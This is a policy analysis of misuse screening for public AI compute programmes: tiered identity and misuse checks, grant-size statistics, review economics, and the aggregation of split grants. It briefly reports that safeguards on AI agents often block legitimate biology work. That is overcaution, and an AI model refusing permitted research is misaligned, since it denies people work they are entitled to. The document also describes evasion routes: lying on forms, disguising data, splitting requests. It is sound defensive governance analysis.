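AI companies can base their checks on what the user wants the model to do. For example, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives verified users access to cyber capabilities that the company restricts for everyone else, however much computing they need. Righetti and colleagues suggest similar programmes for powerful biological models. Such checks match the risk better than checks based on grant size. However, a company can enforce them because it runs the model on its own servers, and a public programme lacks that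 control when users bring their own open-weight models.

Company restrictions could also send more of these projects to public computers. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports, based on interviews, that safeguards on AI agents often block legitimate biology work. A researcher blocked this way might reasonably download an open model and apply for a small grant to run it.

| Trigger | What it would pick out | Main weakness | Can staff check the answer? |
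|---|---|---|---|
| Size of grant | New general-purpose models; large-scale diversion | Misses cheap fine-tuning and most runs of existing models | Yes, from the request and usage records |
| Research field | Most biological models | Far too many harmless projects | Partly, from the team's past work |
| Type of data | Models trained on pathogens or restricted datasets | Little use for cyber misuse | Yes, by comparing files with the form |
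| Model to be modified | Projects that build on a powerful or restricted model | Needs an up-to-date list | Yes, unless the team disguises the files |
| Planned release of weights | Models that nobody could later withdraw | Many harmless applicants plan to release | Only after the project |
| Capability requested | Users who want a restricted ability | Hard to enforce on open-weight models | Mostly by the company that runs the model |

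### Two minutes on the form

A short question is worth asking if honest applicants will give different answers and staff have some way to catch a false one. "Could your project be misused?" fails on both counts, because almost everyone will say no and nobody can prove them wrong. An applicant could answer these four in about two minutes:

1. Will you train a new model, modify an existing one, only run one, or none of these? Name any existing model.
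2. Will you use data on pathogens or toxins, or any dataset with restricted access?
3. Will you try to restore or test an ability that the model's developer removed or restricted?
4. Will anyone outside the team receive the weights of a model you train or modify?

The linguist from the first section would name her speech-recognition model, answer no to the second and third questions, and probably answer yes to the fourth. Her application should go through without specialist review, because publishing a speech model for a language with few recordings is no cause for concern. A team that wanted to repeat the Evo 2 experiment would name a model with known exclusions and answer yes to the second and third questions. Those answers should be enough to send the request to a specialist, even though it is for only 380 GPU-hours. The specialist may well approve it, since people who test safeguards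 have good reasons to do this work.

A malicious applicant can lie, but the first two answers are specific enough for staff to check against the files on the machine, and a false statement about a dataset is much easier to act on than a suspicion about someone's motives. The questions would be least useful against someone who wants to use an ordinary coding model for cyberattacks. That person could truthfully name the same model as hundreds of honest applicants and answer no to everything else.

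## What it costs to review only the largest grants

A few projects receive most of the computing time, so reviewing only the largest grants covers most of it with few reviews. In one large American programme, the biggest 5% of grants held 69% of the hours. But if every grant is equally likely to cause harm, reviewing that 5% covers only 5% of the risk. Whether to review the rest depends on the chance of misuse, which nobody knows, and on the burden of a review, much of which falls on honest applicants who have to wait.

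### How unequal the grants are

The most detailed figures come from XSEDE, the programme that ACCESS replaced in 2022. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) examined 13,226 allocations awarded between July 2011 and December 2016, totalling 7.9 billion service units. On nearly every machine, a unit was one hour on one processor core. The median allocation was about 50,000 units and the mean was roughly 12 times that.

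| Allocations by size | Number | Units (millions) | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 133 | 2,816 | 36% |
| Top 5% | 662 | 5,470 | 69% |
| Top 25% | 3,525 | 7,441 | 94% |
| Bottom 25% | 3,512 | 49 | 0.6% |

These figures imply the top 10% held about 75% or more. Simakov and colleagues counted a project with time on three machines as three allocations, so the shares by project could differ somewhat.

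The pattern continued under ACCESS. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) covers the computing that people actually used from September 2022 to December 2023, measured in ACCESS Credit Equivalents, each worth one processor-hour on a machine called Expanse. The top 10% of lead researchers accounted for just under 80% of the total, and the top 10% of individual users for about 90%. These figures exclude cloud machines.

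Both studies cover all of science, and much of the heaviest use has nothing to do with AI. Simakov and colleagues found that XSEDE's top 1% were more likely than other users to run standard programs such as WRF, which forecasts weather, and NAMD, which simulates molecules. An officer could set most of these projects aside by asking whether they involve an AI model. AI projects may also be distributed differently. According to White and colleagues, GPU work was still a small part of ACCESS computing in 2023, though its share had tripled in three years.

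When a programme accepts only big projects, its grants differ much less in size, so reviewing only the largest covers a smaller share of the computing time. ALCF's *2025 Award List*, from one of the computing centres behind INCITE, includes a project with 250,000 node-hours and another with nearly 1.8 million across two centres. Argonne National Laboratory highlighted others with 500,000 and 600,000 node-hours on Frontier. If every award fell between the smallest and largest of these, a sevenfold range, the top 5% could hold at most 27% of the hours. INCITE would do better to review every project that trains a model, rather than only the largest.

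### The Pareto distribution

A distribution is heavy-tailed if a few very large values make up much of the total. Wealth and computing time are both heavy-tailed. Human height isn't, because the tallest 5% of adults account for only slightly more than 5% of the total height.

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest grant has size m, the fraction of grants larger than x is (m/x)^a, where a is the tail index. A lower a means more unequal grant sizes. With a = 1.2, the number of grants above a given size falls by a factor of about 2.3 each time that size doubles.

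The share held by the largest grants follows in three steps, provided that a is greater than 1:

1. The largest fraction q of grants begins at size m × q^(−1/a).
2. The average of all grants above any given size is a/(a−1) times that size. The average grant in the top fraction q is therefore q^(−1/a) times the average of all grants.
3. Multiplying by q, the fraction of grants in the group, gives its share of the total: q × q^(−1/a) = q^((a−1)/a).

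With a = 1.2, the top 1% of grants hold about 46% of the hours, the top 5% hold 61% and the top 10% hold 68%.

XSEDE's allocations fit this model only roughly. The top 1% held 36%, compared with the 46% the model predicts, while the top 5% held 69%, compared with a predicted 61%. Matching the figures for the top 1%, 5% and 25% would require tail indices of 1.29, 1.14 and 1.05 respectively.

The programme's rules probably explain some of the mismatch. No project can receive more time than a machine has, which limits the largest grants. XSEDE also made 5,447 small start-up awards, with a median of 50,000 units. These made up about 41% of allocations but only 4% of the units. An administrator with a list of past awards doesn't need the formula and can instead sort the grants by size and add them up.

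### Hours covered and hazard covered

Here, a grant's hazard is the chance that it leads to serious misuse multiplied by the resulting harm. Reviewing only the largest 5% of XSEDE's allocations would leave 12,564 unreviewed. If hazard is proportional to hours, those reviews would cover 69% of the total hazard. If every grant has the same hazard, they would cover only 5%. The second assumption is somewhat plausible because adapting an open-weight model can take only a few hundred GPU-hours.

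Reviewing the largest 5% of grants would probably cover somewhere between 5% and 69% of the hazard. If half of the hazard comes from work that needs a lot of compute, such as training new models, and half from things that any grant allows, the reviews would cover half of 69% plus half of 5%, or 37%.

Hazard may instead rise more slowly than grant size. If it rises with the square root of size, a grant 100 times as large is 10 times as hazardous. In the Pareto model, the top fraction q of grants then accounts for q^(1−0.5/a) of the hazard, so the top 5% accounts for only 17%.

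| Assumption about hazard | Top 1% of grants | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to hours, XSEDE data | 36% | 69% | About 75% or more |
| Proportional to hours, Pareto with a = 1.2 | 46% | 61% | 68% |
| Half proportional to hours, half equal, XSEDE data | 18% | 37% | About 42% or more |
| Square root of hours, Pareto with a = 1.2 | 7% | 17% | 26% |
| Equal in every grant | 1% | 5% | 10% |

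Starting with the largest grants still makes sense in the half-and-half case, because a grant in the top 5% carries about 11 times as much hazard, on average, as one in the other 95%. But the smaller grants together carry 63% of the total. A programme could truthfully announce that 69% of its computing had passed a misuse review and still have missed most of the hazard.

### How much reviewers already do

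Reviewers are already busy judging the science. The NAIRR Pilot had received more than 600 requests by 2025, according to slides from that year. With the pilot's minimum of two reviewers per request, that would mean at least 1,200 reviews. ACCESS relied on 99 volunteer reviewers in its first year, when it had 10,962 active users.

Applicants in Britain's *AI open access call* each reviewed up to five other applications, so a round with 100 applications could require 500 reviews, but the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, has used a similar system since 2021. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) covers more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews since 2011, or about eight reviews per proposal, including reviews by the panels ALMA used before. ALMA still reviews its Large Programs separately. A compute programme could similarly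 have fellow applicants judge the science and specialists check the largest proposals for misuse.

Canada's experience suggests that raising a tier limit relieves reviewers only temporarily. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs the national research computers with regional partners, received 702 applications in its 2025 competition, up from 366 in 2016. More than 100 volunteer experts judge the science, and staff check the technical side. Even with only one expert per application, each expert would have up to seven to read on average, or fewer if some renewals skip the scientific review.

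In 2024 the Alliance raised the minimum request, mainly to reduce applications. The new minimum for GPUs was worth about C$29,000 at the Alliance's 2025 cost rates. Applications fell by 37 that year and rose by 32 the next. A misuse review of the largest 5% would have covered 35 projects in 2025, which a small team could manage.

A review of those 35 projects would still miss some heavy users. Any Canadian researcher with an active account can use spare capacity without entering the competition, and the Alliance says that many groups reach or exceed the competition's minimum this way. In 2025 the awards covered 70% of GPU capacity. To catch these heavy users, a programme with a similar policy would need to apply its tier limit to hours used as well as hours granted.

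For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven organisations that run or oversee research computing in Britain. They concluded that manual review holds back allocation more than hardware does. Operators told them that allocation reviews take around 60 to 100 person-hours. DiRAC, a computing service for physics and astronomy, assesses about 67 applications a round. If those hours cover a whole round of that size, each application gets 54 to 90 minutes. A 15-minute misuse check on every application would add about 17 hours, while checking only the three largest would add 45 minutes.

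### When a review is worth its cost

A programme should review a grant when the harm it expects the review to prevent exceeds the cost of reviewing:

chance of serious misuse × chance that review prevents it × harm > reviewers' time + cost of delay

The second term allows for applicants who are refused and then rent the same computing elsewhere. The cost of delay is the work that honest applicants lose while they wait. A programme that often refuses harmless projects should also add the work lost to those refusals to the right-hand side.

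This example uses illustrative figures to compare a small grant of 500 GPU-hours with a large one of 1.4 million. Serious misuse of either would cause $100 million of harm. A review has a 50% chance of preventing that misuse for the large grant but only a 10% chance for the small one, because 500 GPU-hours are cheap to rent elsewhere. Reviewers cost $100 an hour. A week's delay loses each researcher on the team a fifth of a week's work, worth $400.

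Reviewing the small grant takes one reviewer an hour and delays one researcher, for a total cost of $500. Reviewing the large grant takes two specialists a day each and delays a team of six, for a total cost of $4,000.

| Chance of serious misuse | Harm prevented, small grant (cost $500) | Harm prevented, large grant (cost $4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
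| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $500 |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 | $50 |

The small review breaks even when the chance of misuse is 1 in 20,000, and the large one at 1 in 12,500. The small grant is worth reviewing at a slightly lower chance of misuse because its review costs less. The argument for favouring large grants depends on whether they are more likely to be misused or could do more damage. If the large grant could cause ten times the harm, its review would break even at 1 in 125,000.

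Nobody knows the real chance of serious misuse anywhere near this accurately, and even a long record without incidents would leave it very uncertain. Suppose none of XSEDE's 13,226 allocations led to serious misuse. A standard statistical rule for events that have never happened puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 3 divided by the number of cases, here about 1 in 4,400. That is more than four times the chance at which reviewing a small grant breaks even. Lowering the limit to 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 grants without an incident, and the programme would have to be confident that it would have noticed one. XSEDE's record is also a poor guide to what people might do with today's open-weight models.

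The cost of a check is easier to improve. Delay accounts for $400 of the $500 for a small grant, so checking applicants while they are already waiting would save far more than finding cheaper reviewers. If a misuse check fit within the two weeks that NAIRR allows for reviewing a start-up request, it would cost only the reviewer's $100 and would break even at 1 in 100,000. Larger requests leave even more time. When one is submitted by the 15th of a month, the pilot typically decides by the end of the following month, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

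Good questions on the application form would also help, by directing reviewers to the small grants most likely to cause harm. Suppose the four questions from the previous section flagged 3% of small grants, and those grants accounted for half of the hazard. A flagged grant would be about 17 times as hazardous as the average small grant. Reviewing it would be worthwhile at the full $500 even if the average chance of misuse across small grants were only about 1 in 330,000.

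### Random checks on small grants

For small grants that raise no flags, a programme could use the spot checks that Heim and Anderljung suggested, picking a few projects at random to see whether the work matches the application. These checks take place after a project has started, so they don't delay its start.

Suppose a programme has 800 projects, like the NAIRR pilot, and gives its largest 40 a full review. Reviewing the other 760 in advance at $500 each would cost $380,000, including $304,000 from delay. Randomly checking 5% of them instead would require 38 one-hour checks and cost $3,800.

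The checks would show whether staff can trust the forms. If one form in ten were materially wrong, and a check always revealed it, 38 checks would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. They would reveal very little about serious misuse, which is much rarer. Even if all 38 projects were fine, the upper limit on the rate of serious misuse would be about 8% by the same statistical rule.

Random checks may also deter people who would be embarrassed to be caught, such as a researcher tempted to use a grant for a side business. They would do less to deter a determined attacker, who might well accept a 1-in-20 chance of a check.

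Staff should draw the sample from projects that have already run a job. Simakov and colleagues found that 55% of the smallest quarter of XSEDE allocations were never used, so more than half of any advance reviews of them would have been wasted. The check should come soon after the first job, before the user has time to train a model and copy it off the machine.

Programmes already do some of this work for other reasons. DiRAC follows up when small projects use less than 50% of their hours or large ones less than 80%, and Zachariadis and colleagues recommend that operators compare the hours people request with the hours they use. Staff could use the same records to see when a project in the random sample had started. Random selection also makes the conversation easier, because staff can honestly tell the researcher that nobody suspects them.

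Small projects may need this attention partly because staff have little time to get to know them. *Longitudinal user and usage patterns in the XSEDE user community* reports that heavy users tended somewhat to stay heavy users, while small projects were more often short-lived. A specialist who reviews the largest grants will see some of the same teams again and can build on earlier reviews, but many small projects will end before anyone looks at them a second time.

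## Choosing the checks for each tier

A programme can verify every applicant's email address or university login at almost no cost, but this only identifies the applicant and doesn't show what the project could do. Any combination of checks will delay some honest people and still won't reliably stop a respected professor who lies.

### Eight checks and their costs

The table runs roughly from the cheapest check to the most expensive. The times and prices are guesses, to give a sense of scale.

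| Check | What it establishes | What it misses | Cost to applicant | Cost to programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational email | The applicant can read mail at that organisation | Stolen, shared or leftover accounts | Seconds | Almost nothing |
| Institutional login | The organisation currently recognises the account | Stolen logins | A minute | Almost nothing after setup |
| Identity documents | The applicant's legal name | Who employs or directs the applicant | Ten minutes and some privacy | A few dollars, plus staff time when a check fails |
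| Employer confirmation | The job is real and the employer knows about the project | An employer who is part of the plan | Days of waiting | 15 minutes |
| Stated purpose | What the applicant has promised to do | Lies and changes of plan | An hour | Five minutes |
| Misuse questionnaire | Whether the project has known warning signs | False answers; misuse of ordinary coding models | Two minutes | Seconds, plus a review of each flagged project |
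| Expert misuse review | Whether the project, as described, could cause serious harm | Whatever the applicant left out | Days or weeks of waiting | An hour to two days of specialist time |
| Checks on use | Whether the work matches the application | Anything the user does after copying a model off the machine | Some confidentiality | About an hour per project, plus record-keeping |

For an institutional login, the programme sends applicants to their own university's sign-in page, and the university confirms that the account is active. This is slightly better evidence than an email address, because some universities let people keep their address after they leave. Small colleges and companies may not belong to a shared login network, so the programme needs another way to check their applicants.

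Checking documents usually means comparing a passport photo with a live picture of the applicant. Staff can then look up the legal name on restricted lists and find the person later if something goes wrong. If the applicant is a company, staff also need to know who owns or controls it. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* explains that the US Treasury's financial-crime agency distinguishes verifying an owner's identity from confirming that they own or control the company. Banks may take the customer's word about ownership unless they have reason to doubt it.

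Employer confirmation is most useful when staff find the employer's contact details themselves. An employment contract supplied by the applicant is weaker evidence. Neither helps much with a two-person start-up, because the founder would be confirming her own job.

An applicant's stated purpose is hard to verify. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) point out that some cloud companies sell services that technically prevent the company from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how many chips the customer orders and how the chips are networked, which tend to differ between training a model and running one. Staff can compare even an unverified statement with later use, and the programme can end the grant if the statement was false.

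Expert reviewers should be able to attach conditions as well as approve or refuse. A specialist might ask the team to leave out one dataset or to keep the finished model on the programme's machine.

Checks on use can start with records that operators already keep for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as usable now. He also reports that software has identified AI training jobs with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work.

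Knowing that a job trains a model doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, makes this point about usage totals, which look the same for a harmful model and a harmless one of similar size. Inspecting the data and code would reveal more but would compromise the user's confidentiality. A public programme can make inspection a condition of the grant, though start-ups with trade secrets will probably object more than academics.

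### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

Banks must find out who their customers are and watch for suspicious activity. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute to run similar "know-your-customer" checks.

Under this scheme, a customer would supply its company registration, address and tax number, and the names of its directors and board members. Key staff and beneficial owners would give their birth date, nationality, home address and a government identity number. A beneficial owner is someone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask for a general statement of purpose and report high-risk customers to the government. Possible warning signs include unclear funding and a request for far more compute than the most advanced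 models usually need.

Egan and Heim suggested starting checks at the training compute of GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. They cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4. At $2 per GPU-hour, that sum would buy 25 million GPU-hours, about 18 times the largest grant in Britain's Open Access call.

They chose a high threshold to spare smaller developers, accepting that some smaller models with biological or chemical risks would fall below it. They also suggested combining their scheme with a broader one, so that every cloud customer would get a light identity check and only the largest would get the full investigation. This combination is much closer to what a public programme needs.

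A cloud provider doesn't always know in advance how much compute a customer will use. Egan and Heim propose that the provider count chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. They would require it to cut off access at the threshold unless the checks are complete. They expect few customers to end up near the threshold, because most AI projects need either far less compute or far more.

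For a tier limit of 70,000 H100-hours, the warnings would come at 35,000 and 56,000. A team using 23 GPUs would reach the limit 25 days after the second warning, but a team using 1,000 GPUs would reach it in 14 hours. No specialist can do a proper review in 14 hours, so a programme should also base its warnings on how soon the team will reach the limit at its current pace.

Egan and Heim expect their scheme to cost little because it covers so few customers. Banks' experience is a reason to be cautious about extending it to everyone. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, though that figure covers much more than identity checks.

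### The US proposal on foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks that would apply to far smaller customers, but only foreign ones. The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (2024), would require American cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

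In an earlier consultation, companies had told the department that they normally require an email address and a payment method but collect no other standard set of details. Some respondents thought skilled attackers would evade any identity check. The think tank ITIF later objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that collecting and sharing customers' details would create new privacy risks and make American providers less competitive.

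The department closed the consultation on 29 April 2024 and has apparently not finished the rule. In April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the rule as "processing consultation". President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports, but the identity requirement comes from a separate order of January 2021.

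The department has since introduced a different rule under its export-control powers, effective 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters of advanced chips must find out how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether anyone in China or certain other countries owns or controls them. Neither measure targets domestic researchers, so an American public programme still has to design its own checks.

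### Releasing a grant in stages

UKRI's Innovator call, a predecessor of the Open Access round, offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. UKRI expected applicants to have used a smaller grant first, but newcomers could still apply. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes the first month as an assessment period for these newcomers. They would receive the full award only after showing that their planned use was feasible and scalable, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours, which takes about 14 GPUs running continuously for a month.

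Staged release could also allow time for a misuse review in tiers where applicants are promised a quick answer. For example, EuroHPC JU could release the first 10,000 hours of a 50,000-hour Fast Lane grant within its usual four working days. A team using 23 GPUs would take about 18 days to use those hours, and a specialist could review the project during that time without delaying the team. The specialist could also examine the team's real data files and early results, as well as its promises.

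The programme would need a different test from UKRI's, because a dangerous project can use 10,000 hours as easily as a harmless one. The specialist would have to compare the early work with the application before releasing the remaining hours.

The first stage also provides enough hours to do harm. It would cover 33 fine-tuning runs like the 300-hour example, and the team could finish one before the specialist began the review. Staged release therefore works best for projects that need most of their hours to produce anything dangerous, such as training a new general-purpose model. A project with a worrying answer on its form should wait for the specialist's review before running its first job.

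The last stage shouldn't come too late, either. If a specialist stops a training run at 80%, the team may be able to copy the unfinished model and complete it elsewhere. An earlier decision leaves less to copy, and the operator could also keep the model's weights on the machine until the review is over.

### An illustrative ladder

The four tiers below are this reference's own example, and no programme uses them. On H100s, the limits of 70,000 and 700,000 GPU-hours correspond to about 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

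| Tier | GPU-hours | Checks before the first job | Checks on use | Decision time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | Up to 1,000 | Login or organisational email, restricted lists, short purpose, four misuse questions | Random spot checks | 2 working days | Duty allocations officer |
| Standard | 1,000 to 70,000 | Starter checks, identity documents, employer confirmation | Files compared with the form; random spot checks | 5 working days | Allocations manager |
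| Large | 70,000 to 700,000 | Standard checks, merit review, one misuse specialist | Same specialist compares early work with the plan after 10,000 hours | 6 weeks | Head of allocations |
| Major | Over 700,000 | Large checks, second specialist, company ownership, plan for storing and releasing the model | Release in four stages, with a specialist's approval for each | 3 months | Programme director |

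At any tier, if an answer to the misuse questions is worrying, the application goes to a specialist, who gets up to five extra working days. Projects with no AI model skip the misuse review. Only the programme director can refuse a grant because of possible misuse, and must give written reasons. In UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route* (2025), by contrast, a "Delivery Team" makes the final decision, which makes it harder for an applicant to know whom to ask about a mistake.

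Suppose a biology lecturer at a small college wants 12,000 GPU-hours to train a model that recognises crop diseases from leaf photographs. His request falls in the Standard tier. His college doesn't belong to a login network, so he uses his work email. His passport check takes ten minutes. But the college has no grants office, and the dean, who has to confirm his job, is away for eight working days.

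He also answers yes to the question about pathogen data, because some of his photographs show a fungus. The application takes four days to reach a specialist, who clears it in a few minutes. The manager can then give him 1,000 hours under Starter rules while everyone waits for the dean. He gets the full grant three days late, and the programme changes its question to ask about pathogen sequences and laboratory data rather than anything to do with disease.

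Suppose a professor at a famous university requests 60,000 hours for a study of protein stability, but secretly plans to retrain an open-weight genome model on the human viruses its developer left out. His login and passport are genuine, the university confirms his job, and he answers no to every question about dangerous work, so he gets the grant within five working days.

The retraining job needs 300 GPU-hours, so it takes three hours on 100 GPUs. A spot check the following week would be too late to prevent it, and if staff sample 5% of projects, they probably won't check his. The best chance of stopping him is to compare his files with the form before the job starts, but that fails if he encrypts or disguises the virus data. Moving him up a tier wouldn't help much, because a specialist reading his proposal would see an ordinary protein project.

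The identity checks still help deter him, because the programme knows who he is and he has a career to lose. They would deter him less if he planned to disappear. His connections could help him if a specialist became suspicious, so the programme should bar his collaborators from reviewing the project and record the reasons whenever a manager overrules a specialist.

### Wrongful refusals and appeals

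Serious misuse is probably rare, so even a careful reviewer will refuse many more honest applicants than malicious ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 small-grant applicants plan serious misuse, and a specialist review stops 80% of them but wrongly refuses 2% of honest applicants. Reviewing everyone would stop 8 malicious applicants and refuse about 200 honest ones.

If staff reviewed only the 3% whose answers raised a flag, and those included half of the malicious applicants, they would stop 4 malicious applicants and wrongly refuse about 6 honest ones. That is half as many malicious applicants stopped as when staff review everyone, but 194 fewer honest ones refused. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever misuse is much rarer than reviewers' mistakes. Attaching conditions to a doubtful project will often be better than refusing it.

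When a check delays applicants by mistake, most of the harm falls on them. An established laboratory can often use its own machines while it waits, but a student may lose a term and a start-up may run out of money. The programme loses little, because other projects will use the computing hours.

Heavier checks on large grants can favour established institutions even when reviewers treat everyone alike. Big universities have grants offices and senior people to lead projects. Having senior people helps under rules like the Innovator call's requirement that an academic leader be employed at lecturer level or equivalent. A reviewer who is unsure about a project may reasonably trust a familiar team more than an unknown one, but that trust would also help the dishonest professor.

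The Innovator call's financial rules were an obstacle for small companies too. For experimental development, the computing could make up no more than 45% of a small firm's total project costs. If UKRI had valued 50,000 GPU-hours at $100,000, the firm would have needed at least $122,000 of its own money. Academic organisations had no such requirement. UKRI set these limits to comply with subsidy law, but small companies would face a misuse review in addition to them.

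Staged release makes it easier for newcomers to compete for large grants, since they can build a record during the project instead of needing one to apply. Programmes can also stop repeating identity checks on people they already know. Since February 2026, according to National Law Review, American banks have likewise been able to verify a company's owners when it opens its first account and check again only if they have doubts or see a new risk.

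Neither version of UKRI's Innovator guidance describes an appeal process. Applicants who fail an identity check shouldn't need a formal appeal, because another document or a call to a different manager can fix most problems. A refusal over possible misuse is more serious, so the programme should tell the applicant which part of the project caused concern, without explaining how staff detect false answers. A specialist who wasn't involved in the first decision should then review the case within ten working days, while the programme holds the hours in reserve.

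Programmes also need to separate refusals over possible misuse from the competition for computing time. Where a programme chooses partly by lottery, as UKRI does, a rejected applicant may have been unlucky. Applicants turned down as a possible danger need to be told that this was the reason, or they can't correct a misunderstanding. The programme could publish the number of refusals, the number of successful appeals and the average waiting time for each type of institution. If small colleges wait three times as long as large universities, or win most of their appeals, the director will know which checks to fix.

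## Adding up one applicant's projects, renewals and top-ups

An applicant can easily exceed a tier limit in total if the limit applies to each request separately. Eight grants from UKRI's Gateway route, each subject only to a light review, together provide more than 10²³ FLOP. To catch this, a programme has to add related grants together before comparing them with the limit, much as banks must add up a customer's cash transactions. Deciding which grants to count together is harder than adding them up, because most people who apply repeatedly have good reasons.

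### How one need becomes several requests

Applicants most often need several grants because their work outlasts a single one. A Gateway grant lasts three months and a doctorate takes several years, so a student who uses the machine throughout will need many grants. Programmes also tell people to start small. For example, ACCESS's *Project Types* advises researchers who will eventually need a Maximize award to begin with a smaller project while they wait for the next round.

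One person may also run several projects at once. A researcher with two research grants must report results to two funders, which is easier with separate computing accounts. She may need another account for a class she teaches.

Several colleagues in one laboratory can each submit requests, because postdoctoral researchers often run their own studies and leading a computing project helps their careers. A group may also apply to more than one programme because the machines differ or because one of them is full.

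Someone who wanted to hide a large training run could use the same routes, splitting one need into several requests so that each stays under a limit. Honest groups produce the same pattern, so a high total is a good reason to look at the work but poor evidence of bad intent.

### What the rules allow

UKRI lets a researcher submit any number of Gateway applications, provided that each is "standalone". This probably means that each project must make sense without the others, which would rule out splitting one long training run across eight applications. But the rule refers to applications from the same researcher, so two colleagues could each lead half of one project without breaking it as written.

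The shortage of places probably restrains repeat applicants more than the rule does. Gateway has a limited number of places each fortnight and, within the top group of applications, gives priority to people who have never used the British machines. A researcher on her eighth application would often lose out to these newcomers, but a laboratory would get priority every time if eight members who had never applied each applied once.

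A Gateway project team that has used more than 90% of its hours, and has enough time left to use more, can request a single top-up of 50%. UKRI then reassesses the subsidy, but its published conditions don't include another review of the work.

ACCESS lets a project leader have one project for each research grant that has passed merit review. A researcher with no such grant should put all her research into one project. Close collaborators should make one joint request. Leaders can have any number of extra projects for teaching. At Maximize, where grants have no overall limit, ACCESS normally allows only one project per leader.

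The leader of an Explore, Discover or Accelerate project gets up to half of the tier's credit limit at first and can request the rest once, with a progress report of up to three pages. ACCESS calls the second award a supplement, but unlike UKRI's top-up, it doesn't take the project above the tier's limit.

A project that needs more credits has to move up a tier, and ACCESS then keeps something close to a running total. The upgraded project starts with half of the new limit, minus the credits the team has already used. For example, half of Discover's limit is 750,000 credits, so a team that moves there after using all 400,000 Explore credits would start with 350,000.

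When a research grant ends and the leader renews the project under a later one, ACCESS cancels any unused credits and makes the full credit limit available again. Extensions only add time. A project with no research grant can continue in 12-month steps for up to five years, but within the same credit limit. ACCESS's *How-To* allows extension requests only in a project's last 90 days, and renewals of the smaller projects only in the last 30. Those would be convenient times for staff to recalculate a group's total.

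A team can't pool credits by moving them between projects, but it can carry a model from one project to the next, since a model is only a set of files.

Maximize supplements have no fixed limit, but a machine's operator may refuse them. A programme with misuse tiers that allowed such supplements should add them to the original grant and apply the checks for the combined size.

EuroHPC JU's rules differ by route. Researchers use Benchmark Access to test their software before applying for more time, and EuroHPC JU (2025) accepts several proposals from one applicant at the same monthly cut-off. If all of them pass, the first gets priority and the rest wait until other applicants have had their turn. For code development, EuroHPC JU (2025) offers year-long allocations. The University of Stuttgart's *EuroHPC*, a guide for researchers, lists up to two renewals for those projects and describes the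 larger Regular and Extreme Scale projects as renewable. A university's guide can fall behind the official rules, so applicants should check those first.

EuroHPC JU's descriptions of Playground and Fast Lane mention no limit on repeat awards, though the detailed terms may contain one. The NAIRR pilot's 2024 FAQ set no limit on how many requests a lead researcher could make, but that may have changed.

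### Eight awards of 10,000 hours

Two combinations of Gateway grants exceed the 70,000 H100-hours that correspond to about 10²³ FLOP:

8 awards × 10,000 GPU-hours = 80,000 GPU-hours ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

5 awards × 15,000 GPU-hours, with top-ups = 75,000 GPU-hours ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Every request in both combinations stays within Britain's lightest tier. Taken one after another, the eight awards would last at least two years and the five at least 15 months. If eight colleagues held their awards at the same time, they could keep about 37 GPUs running for three months. Separately obtained compute can serve one training run, either in sequence or in parallel on machines in different places. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain the parallel approach in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.

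A researcher with three merit-reviewed grants could hold three Accelerate projects at ACCESS, totaling 9 million credits. At Jetstream2's rate of 128 credits per H100-hour, that is about 70,300 hours, just enough for 10²³ FLOP. In Europe, two full Fast Lane grants would together provide 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

These totals will usually overstate the largest model a group has trained. An honest group's eight Gateway projects are probably eight different experiments, and none would use more than about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP without a top-up. A programme therefore needs to know whether the group used its grants to train one model or several.

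### How the law counts

The EU and California add up compute by model, no matter how many contracts or grants supplied it. Article 51 of the AI Act, which Casper and colleagues quote, refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", and California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning. If a team trained one language model over eight Gateway grants, the compute from all eight would count under both laws, although California's threshold is nearly a thousand times that total.

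Developers can still lower their count by dividing the work between organisations. Casper and colleagues would therefore treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. If grants followed this rule, two laboratories with a written agreement to build one model would share a single total. The definition would not cover laboratories that cooperate informally, so a programme should also ask whether they are working on the same model.

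Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute used to make models that anyone can download for free, because records of how these models were made are often patchy and everyone can start from them anyway. But a developer could exploit this exclusion by openly releasing a half-trained model, then resuming training as if somebody else had made it. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting the compute for any model the developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began.

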